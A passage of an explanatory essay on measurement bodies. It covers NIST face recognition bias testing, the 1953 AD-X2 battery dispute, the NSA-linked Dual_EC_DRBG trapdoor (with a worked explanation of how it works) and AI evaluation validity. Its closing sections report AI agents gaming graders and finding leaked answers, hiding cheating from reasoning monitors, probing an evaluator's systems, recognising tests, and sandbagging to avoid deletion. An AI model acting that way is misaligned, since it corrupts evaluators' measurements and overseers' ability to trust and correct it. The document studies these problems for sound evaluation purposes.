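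The gap also matters when police search for one face among many. Suppose they compare a photograph with 100 other people from the same group, and each comparison can go wrong independently. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)¹⁰⁰, which is about 1% for A and 9.5% for B. Some search algorithms do not make a series of separate comparisons, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out, so testers have to measure those directly.

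#### The 2019 report

Outside criticism prompted the study. A Georgetown University report had warned about bias in police use of face recognition, and two widely cited MIT studies had found poor accuracy on black women. The MIT studies, however, tested software that guesses a person's gender rather than software that recognises faces. NIST set out to measure whether face recognition had a similar problem.

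In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from mugshots, visa photographs, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. NIST did not train or adjust any algorithm.

For the main comparison between countries, the researchers set each algorithm's threshold on about 93 million impostor comparisons of mugshots, aiming for a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. They then ran 126 algorithms on application photographs of people born in 24 countries. Each algorithm made 195 billion impostor comparisons, matching about 442,000 photographs against a similar number of photographs of other people.

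False match rates often varied across demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were usually highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. When one algorithm compared different people of the same sex and country of birth, its false match rate was 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times higher. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. False non-matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

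The pattern did not hold for every product. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, and Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives with some of the most accurate search algorithms. A House committee chairman wrote to Homeland Security about the findings, and ExecutiveGov's *House Panel Asks DHS to Shed Light on Face Recognition* summarised them as Asians and African Americans being 10 to 100 times more likely to be misidentified. That summary sounds as if it applies to face recognition in general, but the figure depends on the algorithm and the type of error.

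Security reasoning helped produce the bias result. Testers had traditionally paired impostors with targets at random, so an elderly man might be paired with a young woman. A real impostor would steal the passport of someone of the same sex and a similar age and origin. When Grother and colleagues paired people that way, the false match rate rose more than tenfold within each country. Anyone testing how well a border gate keeps out impostors therefore has good reason to break the results down by group, and a civil rights lawyer would want much the same breakdown.

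Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, and they used no surveillance footage or internet images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after mistaken matches in the United States by March 2026. In several well-known cases, police used a poor photograph or ignored evidence that pointed away from the suspect. NIST's ratios describe only the software, so they cannot show how often police will misuse it.

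#### Publicity without a limit

The report led to questions in Congress but not to a general numerical limit. CBP defended its use of facial recognition, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. A CBP official told the House committee that the agency's algorithm came from one of the best-performing vendors in the study, according to Identity Week's *Homeland Security hearing on DHS face recognition use transcript*. The agency was using NIST's results to compare vendors, which is roughly what the programme was for.

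Grother and colleagues noted that the tolerable size of a difference "has never been formally specified in any biometric application". One reason may be that the harm depends heavily on the use. A false match can let a thief into a phone or, in a police search, put an innocent person in jail. A single limit was easier to agree on for radiation, because a roentgen does much the same thing to the body in any hospital.

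Publicity has put some pressure on developers. In 2022 NIST asked for comments on ways to summarise the differences between groups in a single number. One candidate divides the worst group's false match rate by the geometric mean across groups, so that 1 means parity. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that values ranged from just over 6 to more than 300, and that one company was soon advertising its own scores. But vendors have other priorities, and Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a prime incentive for developers in NIST's tests was to reduce false non-matches overall.

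#### The tests in 2025 and 2026

The programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), has continued under an administration that told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. NIST suspended the tests in the summer of 2025, but it did so to bring in new computers and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported that the tests resumed in September after just over a month.

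In June 2026 NIST's page on demographic effects was still online, listing each algorithm's best and worst false match rates and ratios between groups, such as East African to Eastern European faces. Its summary tables dated from 5 March 2025, but NIST was still reporting on the subject elsewhere. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences persisted in one-to-one matching. NIST's tests of age-estimation software also cover differences between groups, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes these as falling among the newest algorithms.

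Since October 2026, NIST has required new entrants to its one-to-many face recognition test to first meet a minimum accuracy standard in one-to-one matching, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The requirement does not limit differences between groups or the sale of products.

This work has continued, which is good evidence that a measurement can survive political hostility to one of the reasons for it. Border agencies still need false match rates, and measuring those rates properly includes separating them by group. The work's survival is weaker evidence that a measurement would last if only a technology's critics wanted it.

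### Does AI evaluation have a sponsor's quantity and an outside rule-maker?

In the radiation and face recognition cases, the sponsor needed the quantity measured anyway, so the safety result cost relatively little extra. Radiologists could not prescribe treatment without a unit of dose, and border agencies could not choose software without error rates. In the radiation and electrical cases, people outside the bureau decided what was acceptable and an authority with legal power adopted their decision, so the bureau did not have to act as a regulator.

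The work got done in all three cases, so we can't tell from them how often measurement bodies left a hazard alone. A sponsor's interest also carries risks, as NIST found with a random number generator and the bureau found with a battery additive. Still, the two conditions are a reasonable test for AI.

AI evaluation partly meets the condition about the quantity. An agency that uses AI agents needs to know how often attackers can hijack them with hidden instructions, and a tester can measure this by counting attempts and successes, much as NIST counts impostor comparisons. But the face tests suggest that the measured rate will understate the risk if testers use only crude attacks, as happened with random impostors.

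Deception is harder to measure than false matches. A false match rate is a share of comparisons between different people, which everyone agrees how to count, but there is no agreed way to count a model's opportunities to deceive its developer. A rate of "1 in 1,000" from one laboratory may therefore not be comparable with another's. Radiology had a similar problem when practitioners relied on reddened skin as a gauge, because they could recognise serious harm but had no common scale for smaller amounts. Military users want AI systems that behave predictably and might eventually pay for a scale for deception, which seems more likely if they have to accept or reject systems based on the number.

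AI safety mostly lacks an outside body that sets limits. California, for example, leaves developers to write the safety frameworks they must follow. NIST's AI consortium has outside members, as the radiation committee did, but it has no agreed limit to offer a legislature. The audits that Illinois will require could create demand for such a limit, since auditors need a standard to audit against.

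Face recognition is the nearest precedent for government AI testing. In 2019, NIST published detailed, credible measurements of how error rates differed across demographic groups. Buyers used them, and some developers improved. Seven years later the differences persist, and no general rule limits how large they may be.

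## When sponsors interfered with measurement and standards

A sponsor who needs an accurate number has reason to protect the people who measure it, but one who wants a particular answer may interfere with their work. In 1953 the Commerce Secretary removed the director of the Bureau of Standards after its tests found that a battery additive didn't work. The dispute was public, and the bureau won it within months. Half a century later, NIST published a random number generator whose output the National Security Agency (NSA) could very probably predict. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American ones. NIST dropped the generator only after a leak.

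### The battery additive AD-X2

Jess Ritchie, a businessman in Oakland, California, sold a powder called AD-X2 for reviving worn-out batteries. When a lead-acid battery is left discharged for a long time, hard crystals of lead sulfate grow on its plates and it becomes difficult to charge. Ritchie told customers to add the powder and then charge the battery slowly, in several cycles. Slow charging helps such a battery even without the powder, so many customers saw dead batteries recover and credited AD-X2.

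The bureau had tested battery additives since 1919 without finding one that helped. Its chemists found that AD-X2 consisted mainly of Epsom salt (magnesium sulfate) and Glauber's salt (sodium sulfate). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, and the Post Office, which was looking into mail fraud, asked for tests. Such work for regulators took up 0.05% of the bureau's budget, according to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history. Ritchie complained that the tests were unfair, and in the second half of 1951 his distributors got 28 senators to write to the bureau.

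In May 1952 Allen Astin, the physicist who ran the bureau, agreed to a test based on Ritchie's procedure. The staff put AD-X2 into half of the batteries, chosen at random. Each battery had a number, and only Astin knew which ones contained the powder, so the people taking the readings couldn't favour either group. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's people examined plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell which were which.

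The untreated batteries made the test informative. Astin later told the Senate that if the bureau had treated every battery, it would have seen the same recoveries that Ritchie's customers reported.

Ritchie wanted the staff to replace some acid with water whenever the liquid's specific gravity, its density relative to water, rose above 1.280. But the powder itself makes the liquid denser, so the treated batteries might have received water when the untreated ones did not, which could have spoiled the comparison. Astin thought they had agreed on a higher limit and on handling every battery on a charging line the same way, but nobody put this in writing. When the test found no benefit, Ritchie called the change in procedure a "ruinous deviation" and rejected the result.

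### Two laboratories disagree

In December 1952 the staff of the Senate's small business committee released test results from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that seemed to contradict the bureau. Keith Laidler, a chemist who had advised Ritchie and now advised the committee, wrote that the results gave "complete support to the claims of the manufacturer". MIT's own report drew no conclusion about whether the product was worth buying.

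The bureau repeated the MIT experiments and could confirm only one of eight effects: treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. This happened only in very dilute acid, like that in a nearly flat battery, and at slow charging rates. A plain mixture of the two salts had the same effect, which undermined Laidler's suggestion that an unnamed impurity made AD-X2 special.

Repeating the work settled the scientific question because it showed why two good laboratories had appeared to disagree. MIT had found a real effect, but under conditions that hardly matter in a car. An Army field trial of 200 batteries, with untreated ones for comparison, had also found no benefit. Two other military sites had reported good results, but the military itself pointed out that one of them had not ruled out that slow charging alone would have worked at least as well.

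### The removal and return of Allen Astin

The dispute had become political by then. Sinclair Weeks, the Commerce Secretary in the new Eisenhower administration, had promised a better climate for business. The historian Martin (2025) describes Ritchie as an entrepreneur who "works the levers of a new presidential administration". When the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail as fraudulent in February 1953, Weeks helped get the order suspended within three days.

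In March, Assistant Secretary Craig Sheaffer stopped the bureau from giving the public any information on battery additives. A Commerce official told the bureau to burn its circular on the subject, but in the end the staff only had to lock the copies away. The head of the bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data in case someone destroyed it. Sheaffer then asked for Astin's resignation. Weeks told the Senate that the bureau was not objective enough "because they discount entirely the play of the market place".

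Weeks had one reasonable complaint. The bureau was not a regulator, but its results could stop a company's advertising and block its mail. It had also departed from its own policy by letting a business group publish findings that named AD-X2. These problems called for clearer publication rules and a way to appeal, but they were a poor reason to withhold the data.

As many as 400 of the bureau's staff threatened to resign. The head of its weapons work warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile program. The physicist Francis Loomis read about the firing in a newspaper and called Enrico Fermi, the incoming president of the American Physical Society, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. On 1 May Astin spoke to roughly 500 physicists about the bureau's values, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science*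 (2024).

Astin was still director then because Weeks had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the battery tests, and its president, Detlev Bronk, had refused unless Astin stayed on in the meantime. Weeks agreed on 17 April, the day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. In August, Weeks reinstated Astin permanently after the bureau's Visiting Committee, a standing group of outside scientists, unanimously urged him to.

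The academy's committee did not report until October. It judged the bureau's tests "excellent" and AD-X2 "without merit", according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). The evidence supported Astin throughout, but he got his job back before the committee reported, largely because Weeks needed help from people who could refuse it.

Even so, the bureau did not recover everything it had lost. NIST found no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on distributing the old circular. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) is marked "administratively restricted", and NIST cleared it for public release only in October 2015. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its first case against Ritchie in 1956, after an examiner decided that satisfied customers counterbalanced the scientific evidence. The bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.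 An AI testing office could win a similar dispute about a model and still decide that testing models by name is not worth the trouble.

### How to rig a random number generator

Computers make secret keys from random numbers. Someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, no matter how strong the encryption is. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing several random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

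This generator uses two public constants, *P* and *Q*. They are points on an elliptic curve, a type of curve on which mathematicians can add points together and therefore multiply a point by a whole number. The generator also holds a secret number, *s*, which changes every round. Leaving out some details, each round works like this:

output = *s* × *Q*

next secret number = *s* × *P*

Suppose the person who chose the constants started with *Q*, picked a private number *d*, and set *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person can multiply any output by *d*:

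*d* × output = *d* × *s* × *Q* = *s* × *P* = next secret number

The insider therefore needs only one output to predict all the later ones. To illustrate with ordinary numbers, suppose *Q* is 5 and *d* is 7, so *P* is 35. If the secret number is 4, the generator outputs 20 and its next secret number is 140. Outsiders see only the 20, but the insider knows *d* and can multiply 20 by 7 to get 140.

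With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 35 by 5, but on a well-chosen elliptic curve there is no publicly known practical way to do the corresponding division. A rigged pair of constants therefore looks just like one chosen honestly.

The real generator takes one coordinate of each point as a number and cuts off 16 bits before releasing it. The insider has to guess the missing bits, but a computer can quickly try all of the about 65,000 possibilities. Cutting off many more bits would have made the attack impractical. It would also have fixed a slight bias in the output, a separate fault that researchers demonstrated in 2006. The NSA told NIST that the bias didn't need fixing, and NIST accepted this.

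### Six years between warning and withdrawal

NIST learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005, as a member of the industry committee drafting a related standard. The response was to let users generate their own constants. But a product still had to include the original constants to pass NIST's validation program, so a cautious company had little reason to generate its own.

In August 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the problem in a talk at a major cryptography conference. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought it to a wider audience that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, so it had no plans to withdraw the algorithm. It issued 73 validation certificates for products containing the generator between July 2008 and March 2014, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014).

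In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA program costing $250 million a year. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) recounts that the program's aims included inserting weaknesses into commercial systems and influencing standards. The news reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. Within days, NIST advised the public to stop using it. In April 2014, NIST removed it from the draft of the revised standard and told buyers to ask vendors whether their products relied on it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014).

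Nobody has published the secret number, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial. The experts in NIST's outside review disagreed about it. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm. Felten's reading is the better one, given the leaked program and the NSA's objection to a fix that would have closed the trapdoor. Even if the NSA had chosen the constants honestly, NIST would have made a serious mistake by asking others to rely on constants it had no way to check.

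### The duty to consult the NSA

A 2002 law directs NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, when it writes security standards. When NIST announced the results of the review, it said the purpose of this consultation is to avoid conflicting rules. Consulting the NSA can also strengthen a standard. In the 1970s the agency changed the internal tables of the government's Data Encryption Standard, and outside researchers later realised that the changes protected it against an attack they had not known about at the time. But the NSA also supported shortening the standard's key from the 64 bits first proposed to 56, which left an attacker with 1/256 as many keys to try.

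The law required NIST only to consult the NSA. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes individual reports from the panel of experts and explains how NIST came to obey the agency. At the time, NIST had no elliptic curve specialist on its staff, and its cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the generators they had contributed. In October 2004 a NIST employee asked where the constants had come from and received the answer that the "NSA had told not to talk about it", but NIST still published them.

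A 1989 agreement between NIST and the NSA made it still harder for NIST to refuse the NSA. A joint working group had to review NIST's security techniques before the public saw them. Either agency could take an unresolved dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could go as far as the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought people might have read this as giving the NSA a veto. The agencies replaced the agreement in 2010, four years after NIST published the generator.

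One NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked whether the generator contained a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one. In the talk *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey (2014), one of the NIST cryptographers involved, lists "many reasons we should have rejected or modified" the algorithm. People who have a duty to consult someone who knows much more than they do can easily treat it as a reason to stop checking, especially when they have other work to finish.

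The review recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, run open competitions where possible, and make sure it could assess and reject the NSA's advice. It also urged NIST's leaders to seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it hindered independent work. NIST began requiring its standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. It released emails, meeting notes and its agreement with the NSA (listed on NIST's page about the review), and started an internal review of its other cryptographic documents (NIST, 2014).

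The panel had about two months for its review, and it could see NIST's communications with the NSA only after the NSA had cleared them. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, wrote that without the source documents he could not tell whether the NSA had put pressure on NIST's staff or managers. Such a review can identify weak procedures more easily than it can determine who exploited them.

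### The unexplained seeds

The affair also revived an older suspicion about the elliptic curves that the NSA generated and NIST has recommended in its digital signature standard since 2000. For some of these curves, the NSA supplied a seed, a starting number that a public procedure scrambles to produce the curve. The scrambling can't practically be reversed, so nobody could pick a weak curve and work back to its seed.

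Someone could still try many seeds and keep one that happened to give a weak curve. In Felten's example, the NSA knows of a secret flaw that affects one curve in a million, so it would need a million attempts on average to find a flawed one. NIST had checked that the published seeds produced the published curves, but it couldn't say how many other seeds the NSA had tried first.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who picked the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves, died in 2023. According to rumour, he had made them by scrambling English sentences. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could recover the original sentences, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

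In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock, not from a sentence. An internal version of its model Claude had worked this out in under half an hour. Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result, as reported that month in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

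This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible. Most experts already doubted there was one, and NIST had told the 2014 panel that researchers knew of no class of weak curves large enough to make such a search practical. But suspicion lasted for a quarter of a century because nobody had published which program the NSA ran and when. After 2013 the suspicion was also reasonable, because the NSA had supplied both the seeds and the constants.

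AI evaluators face the same problem whenever they can try several versions of a test. Suppose a laboratory writes twenty sets of prompts to find out whether a model deceives its developer, then reports only the set on which the model behaved best. Each published answer may be genuine, but readers can't judge the result unless they know about the other nineteen sets. A record of every attempt, including the settings and the exact version of the model, takes little effort to keep at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct later.

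### Protections for a disputed AI test

Outside review helped in both disputes, and NIST could draw on an established visiting committee each time. The review worked better in 1953 because Bronk could withhold something Weeks wanted, while the cryptographers who gave the warning in 2007 had no such power over NIST. Lipner proposed that NIST log all objections and resolve them before issuing a standard, which would at least have forced someone to answer them.

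Publishing the method allowed outsiders to find the possible trapdoor from the algorithm alone, years before the leak. Companies that followed the discussion could choose a different generator. But publication did not make NIST act, and it did not help users who did not know which generator their software contained.

Replication is the hardest of these protections to carry over to AI. MIT didn't need Ritchie's permission to test AD-X2, and anyone with old batteries and Epsom salts could have run a similar test. An unreleased AI model is kept on its developer's computers, and the US center tests it under a voluntary agreement. If the center found that such a model deceived its developer, and the company or the Commerce Secretary disputed the finding, another laboratory would need the developer's consent to repeat the test.

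Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but by then the developer may have changed its safeguards or retrained it. As a closer substitute, the developer could keep a copy of the tested version and agree in advance to let a second body, such as the UK institute, repeat any disputed test. The center could also publish its method and demonstrate it on a model that anyone can download. Other laboratories could then check whether the method works, even if they couldn't check the disputed result.

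Secrecy would weaken even these substitutes, and the transfer of AI testing to security agencies in 2026 makes secrecy more likely. The NSA already belongs to the center's taskforce on national security testing, and the center needs its knowledge of cyber-attacks. But the NSA might prefer not to disclose a flaw in a model that foreign governments use. The center can take the NSA's advice without repeating NIST's mistake if it has enough expertise of its own to tell when the advice is wrong.

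## Testing for cheating and test awareness as a matter of valid measurement

When the Bureau of Standards tested the battery powder AD-X2, Allen Astin hid from his staff which batteries contained it. The batteries themselves could not react to being tested, but an AI agent can. It may look up the answers online, tamper with the program that marks its work, or behave better than usual because it suspects a test. Alignment researchers study such behaviour for what it reveals about the model. A measurement body cares because the scores may be wrong, and the US center has worked on the problem for that reason.

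### Construct validity and external validity

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what its users say it measures. It has construct validity if it captures the concept, or construct, that the evaluator means to measure. If the answers to a set of chemistry problems are widely available online, a high score may reflect memory more than skill in chemistry. A result has external validity if it holds outside the test. An agent that fixes bugs in small, tidy programs might fail to fix them in a bank's forty-year-old software.

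These terms suit safety regulators as well as standards laboratories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, according to *Best Practice*, the guidance from the 2026 Seoul meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. An American evaluator can therefore improve a test's validity without calling the work safety, and a European safety regulator would still recognise it.

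### The US center's search of its own logs

In December 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the US center, published a study of how AI agents had cheated on the center's tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator meant a task to measure and how the task works in practice, so that the model solves it "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement".

They divide the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits the automatic scoring system to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

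The Cybench benchmark consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. The solver has to break into a system or analyse files to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors had posted walkthroughs of many puzzles online. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the letters that flags in that competition start with, and submitted what it found.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs in open-source software, which maintainers fixed long ago. OpenAI's o3 looked up the newer code to see how they had done it. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to repair a program that stopped with an error because an internal check failed, and it disabled the check.

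In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a server through one particular known flaw. GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it counted the task as solved.

| Benchmark | What some models did | Type of cheating | Share of runs solved by cheating (lower bound) |
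|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only suited the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (the center's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the named flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

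CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI models reviewed each transcript, because there were far too many for people to read. The models worked from a list of known tricks for that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. They also saw the intended solution, because without it they tended to mistake unusual but honest work for cheating. Each model gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, and a case counted if the average was at least 5. Staff then checked every case of successful cheating by hand.

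The human check removes false alarms, but it can't recover cheating that the AI reviewers missed. That is why the rates are lower bounds.

The rates also pool several models. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its own rate was 1.0%, five times the figure in the table. In NIST's face recognition tests, a single overall error rate similarly hid differences between groups. The 4.8% rate for CVE-Bench is based on just 15 tasks, a few of which had loopholes that several models found, so it probably reflects those tasks more than how often the models would cheat elsewhere.

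### What 4.8 points do to a score

Suppose the center reports that a model solved 30% of its runs on a benchmark, and that 4.8% of all runs were successes by cheating. The valid success rate is

30% − 4.8% = 25.2%

and about one in six of the apparent successes was not a real one. Since 4.8% is a lower bound, 25.2% is the most that these runs can support. It isn't necessarily the limit of the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the same tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The evaluator can only find out by closing the loophole and running the test again.

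Suppose a second model scores 27% without cheating. The first model's published score is three points higher, though the second did more of the work the test was meant to measure. One of the center's assigned tasks is to compare American and Chinese models, and an official who used such scores to do so could rank them in the wrong order. The Commerce Department wants accurate rankings, which is a good reason to study cheating even under a mandate that doesn't include alignment.

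### The same behaviour as reward hacking

Alignment researchers call much of this reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model try a task many times and reward the attempts that score well. Reward hacking is when the model learns an unintended way to earn the reward, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. NIST's *Background*, a chapter of the same study, explicitly connects the two and raises the possibility that models learn such strategies in training and then use them in the evaluation.

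It also cites earlier evidence from outside government. METR, an independent evaluator, had caught models modifying the scoring code. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic had built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

An alignment researcher would also ask whether the model acted despite understanding that the user would object, and whether training has taught it to prioritize the score over the task. The center's study does not address these questions. NIST explains that validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. It mentions the model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions only in a parenthesis, as "a separate and important issue".

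This restraint was scientifically sound because CAISI had not always told the models the rules, as its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* admits. The Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs, and the CVE-Bench instructions didn't say that the agent had to exploit the named vulnerability. An agent that looks up a public answer when nobody has forbidden it may just be doing the task it was given. The logs could show that some scores were inflated, but they were poor evidence of what the models were trying to do.

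The study's failed cheating attempts are more useful for alignment than the rates in the table. CAISI reports that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct. In CVE-Bench, some models edited their own copy of the target's software, apparently hoping to weaken the real server. Several rewrote the tests that would judge their code, which had no effect on their scores because the scoring system restores the tests before grading.

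Failed cheating doesn't change the score, so a laboratory that only wants a valid score can ignore it. For alignment, it may be as informative as success. A model that tries to rewrite its tests and fails because the evaluator was careful has shown the same inclination as one that gets away with it. (Guessing a flag is much weaker evidence, since people who are stuck on a puzzle also guess.)

### The British count of attempts

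The UK institute, AISI, counted attempts to cheat. Its July 2026 paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* opens with the alignment question: "Can you trust an AI model to do what you intended?" The paper's definition of cheating is closer to misconduct than the American one. A model cheats if it takes a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibit.

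Britain's safety institute tested five models on cyber tasks in which they had to find a flag in a simulated network. All five tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475 runs).

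With 475 runs, chance can move a rate of 14% by about three points in either direction, even if the runs are independent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so these figures are also lower bounds.

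AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes undetected cheating. So the scores can be sound even if the models tested attempt to cheat in roughly one run in ten, but the scores alone don't reveal those attempts.

More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute concludes that how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, matters a great deal. By contrast, the study with impossible benchmarks found that more capable models generally cheated more. Five models from two companies are too few to settle which pattern is typical. The impossible benchmarks are also a rather different test, because their tasks have no honest solution.

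The institute also checked two simple ways to detect cheating, and neither worked well. When it asked the models afterwards, they didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The other method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. The Decoder reports from the institute's charts that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

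In one run, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it unsolvable. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by writing code and running it on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run was an invalid test, a security incident and an alignment failure, so a body with any of the three mandates would have had grounds to investigate it.

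### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it identifies its situation as a test or a likely test. This threatens external validity, because a model that behaves well only in situations it identifies this way will behave worse in use than its test results suggest.

A model can detect that it is being tested without mentioning this in its output. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose internal workings anyone can examine. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. The probes could separate the two and also correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that it affects the model's behavior.

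Later models are less likely to mention that they have noticed a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in tests by the UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who searched those transcripts for remarks about being tested would have found very few.

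AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

How bad is that? It depends on whether the suspicion changes what the model does. To take some invented numbers, suppose a model breaks the rules in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the laboratory's cases, the laboratory will measure

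0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

Suppose the same model suspects a test in only 5% of its ordinary work. Its rate there is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

which is seven times as high. But if the model breaks the rules in 1% of cases whatever it suspects, both rates are 1% and the 96% does no harm. Evaluators could try to measure the difference by looking only at the cases without suspicion. In 500 runs there would be about 20 of them, containing perhaps two violations, which is far too few for a good estimate.

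The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic had reported that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair by the standards of metrology as well as alignment research, because Anthropic identified a source of error without giving its sign or size.

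A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines good results more than bad ones. An evaluator learns little when a model behaves well while suspecting a test, but the suspicion does little to excuse harmful behaviour, because the model could have been wrong. After an incident in the UK institute's own testing, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

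### Scoring badly on purpose

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, makes it look less capable. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

For a security office, underestimating a model's capabilities can be more dangerous than overestimating them. Suppose the center tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model scores low. The model either lacks the knowledge or is hiding it, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. An evaluator might notice if the model got fewer multiple-choice questions right than it would by guessing, but a moderately low score wouldn't raise suspicion. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests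 models for deception, expects the problem to grow because more capable models will probably be better at concealing what they know about a test.

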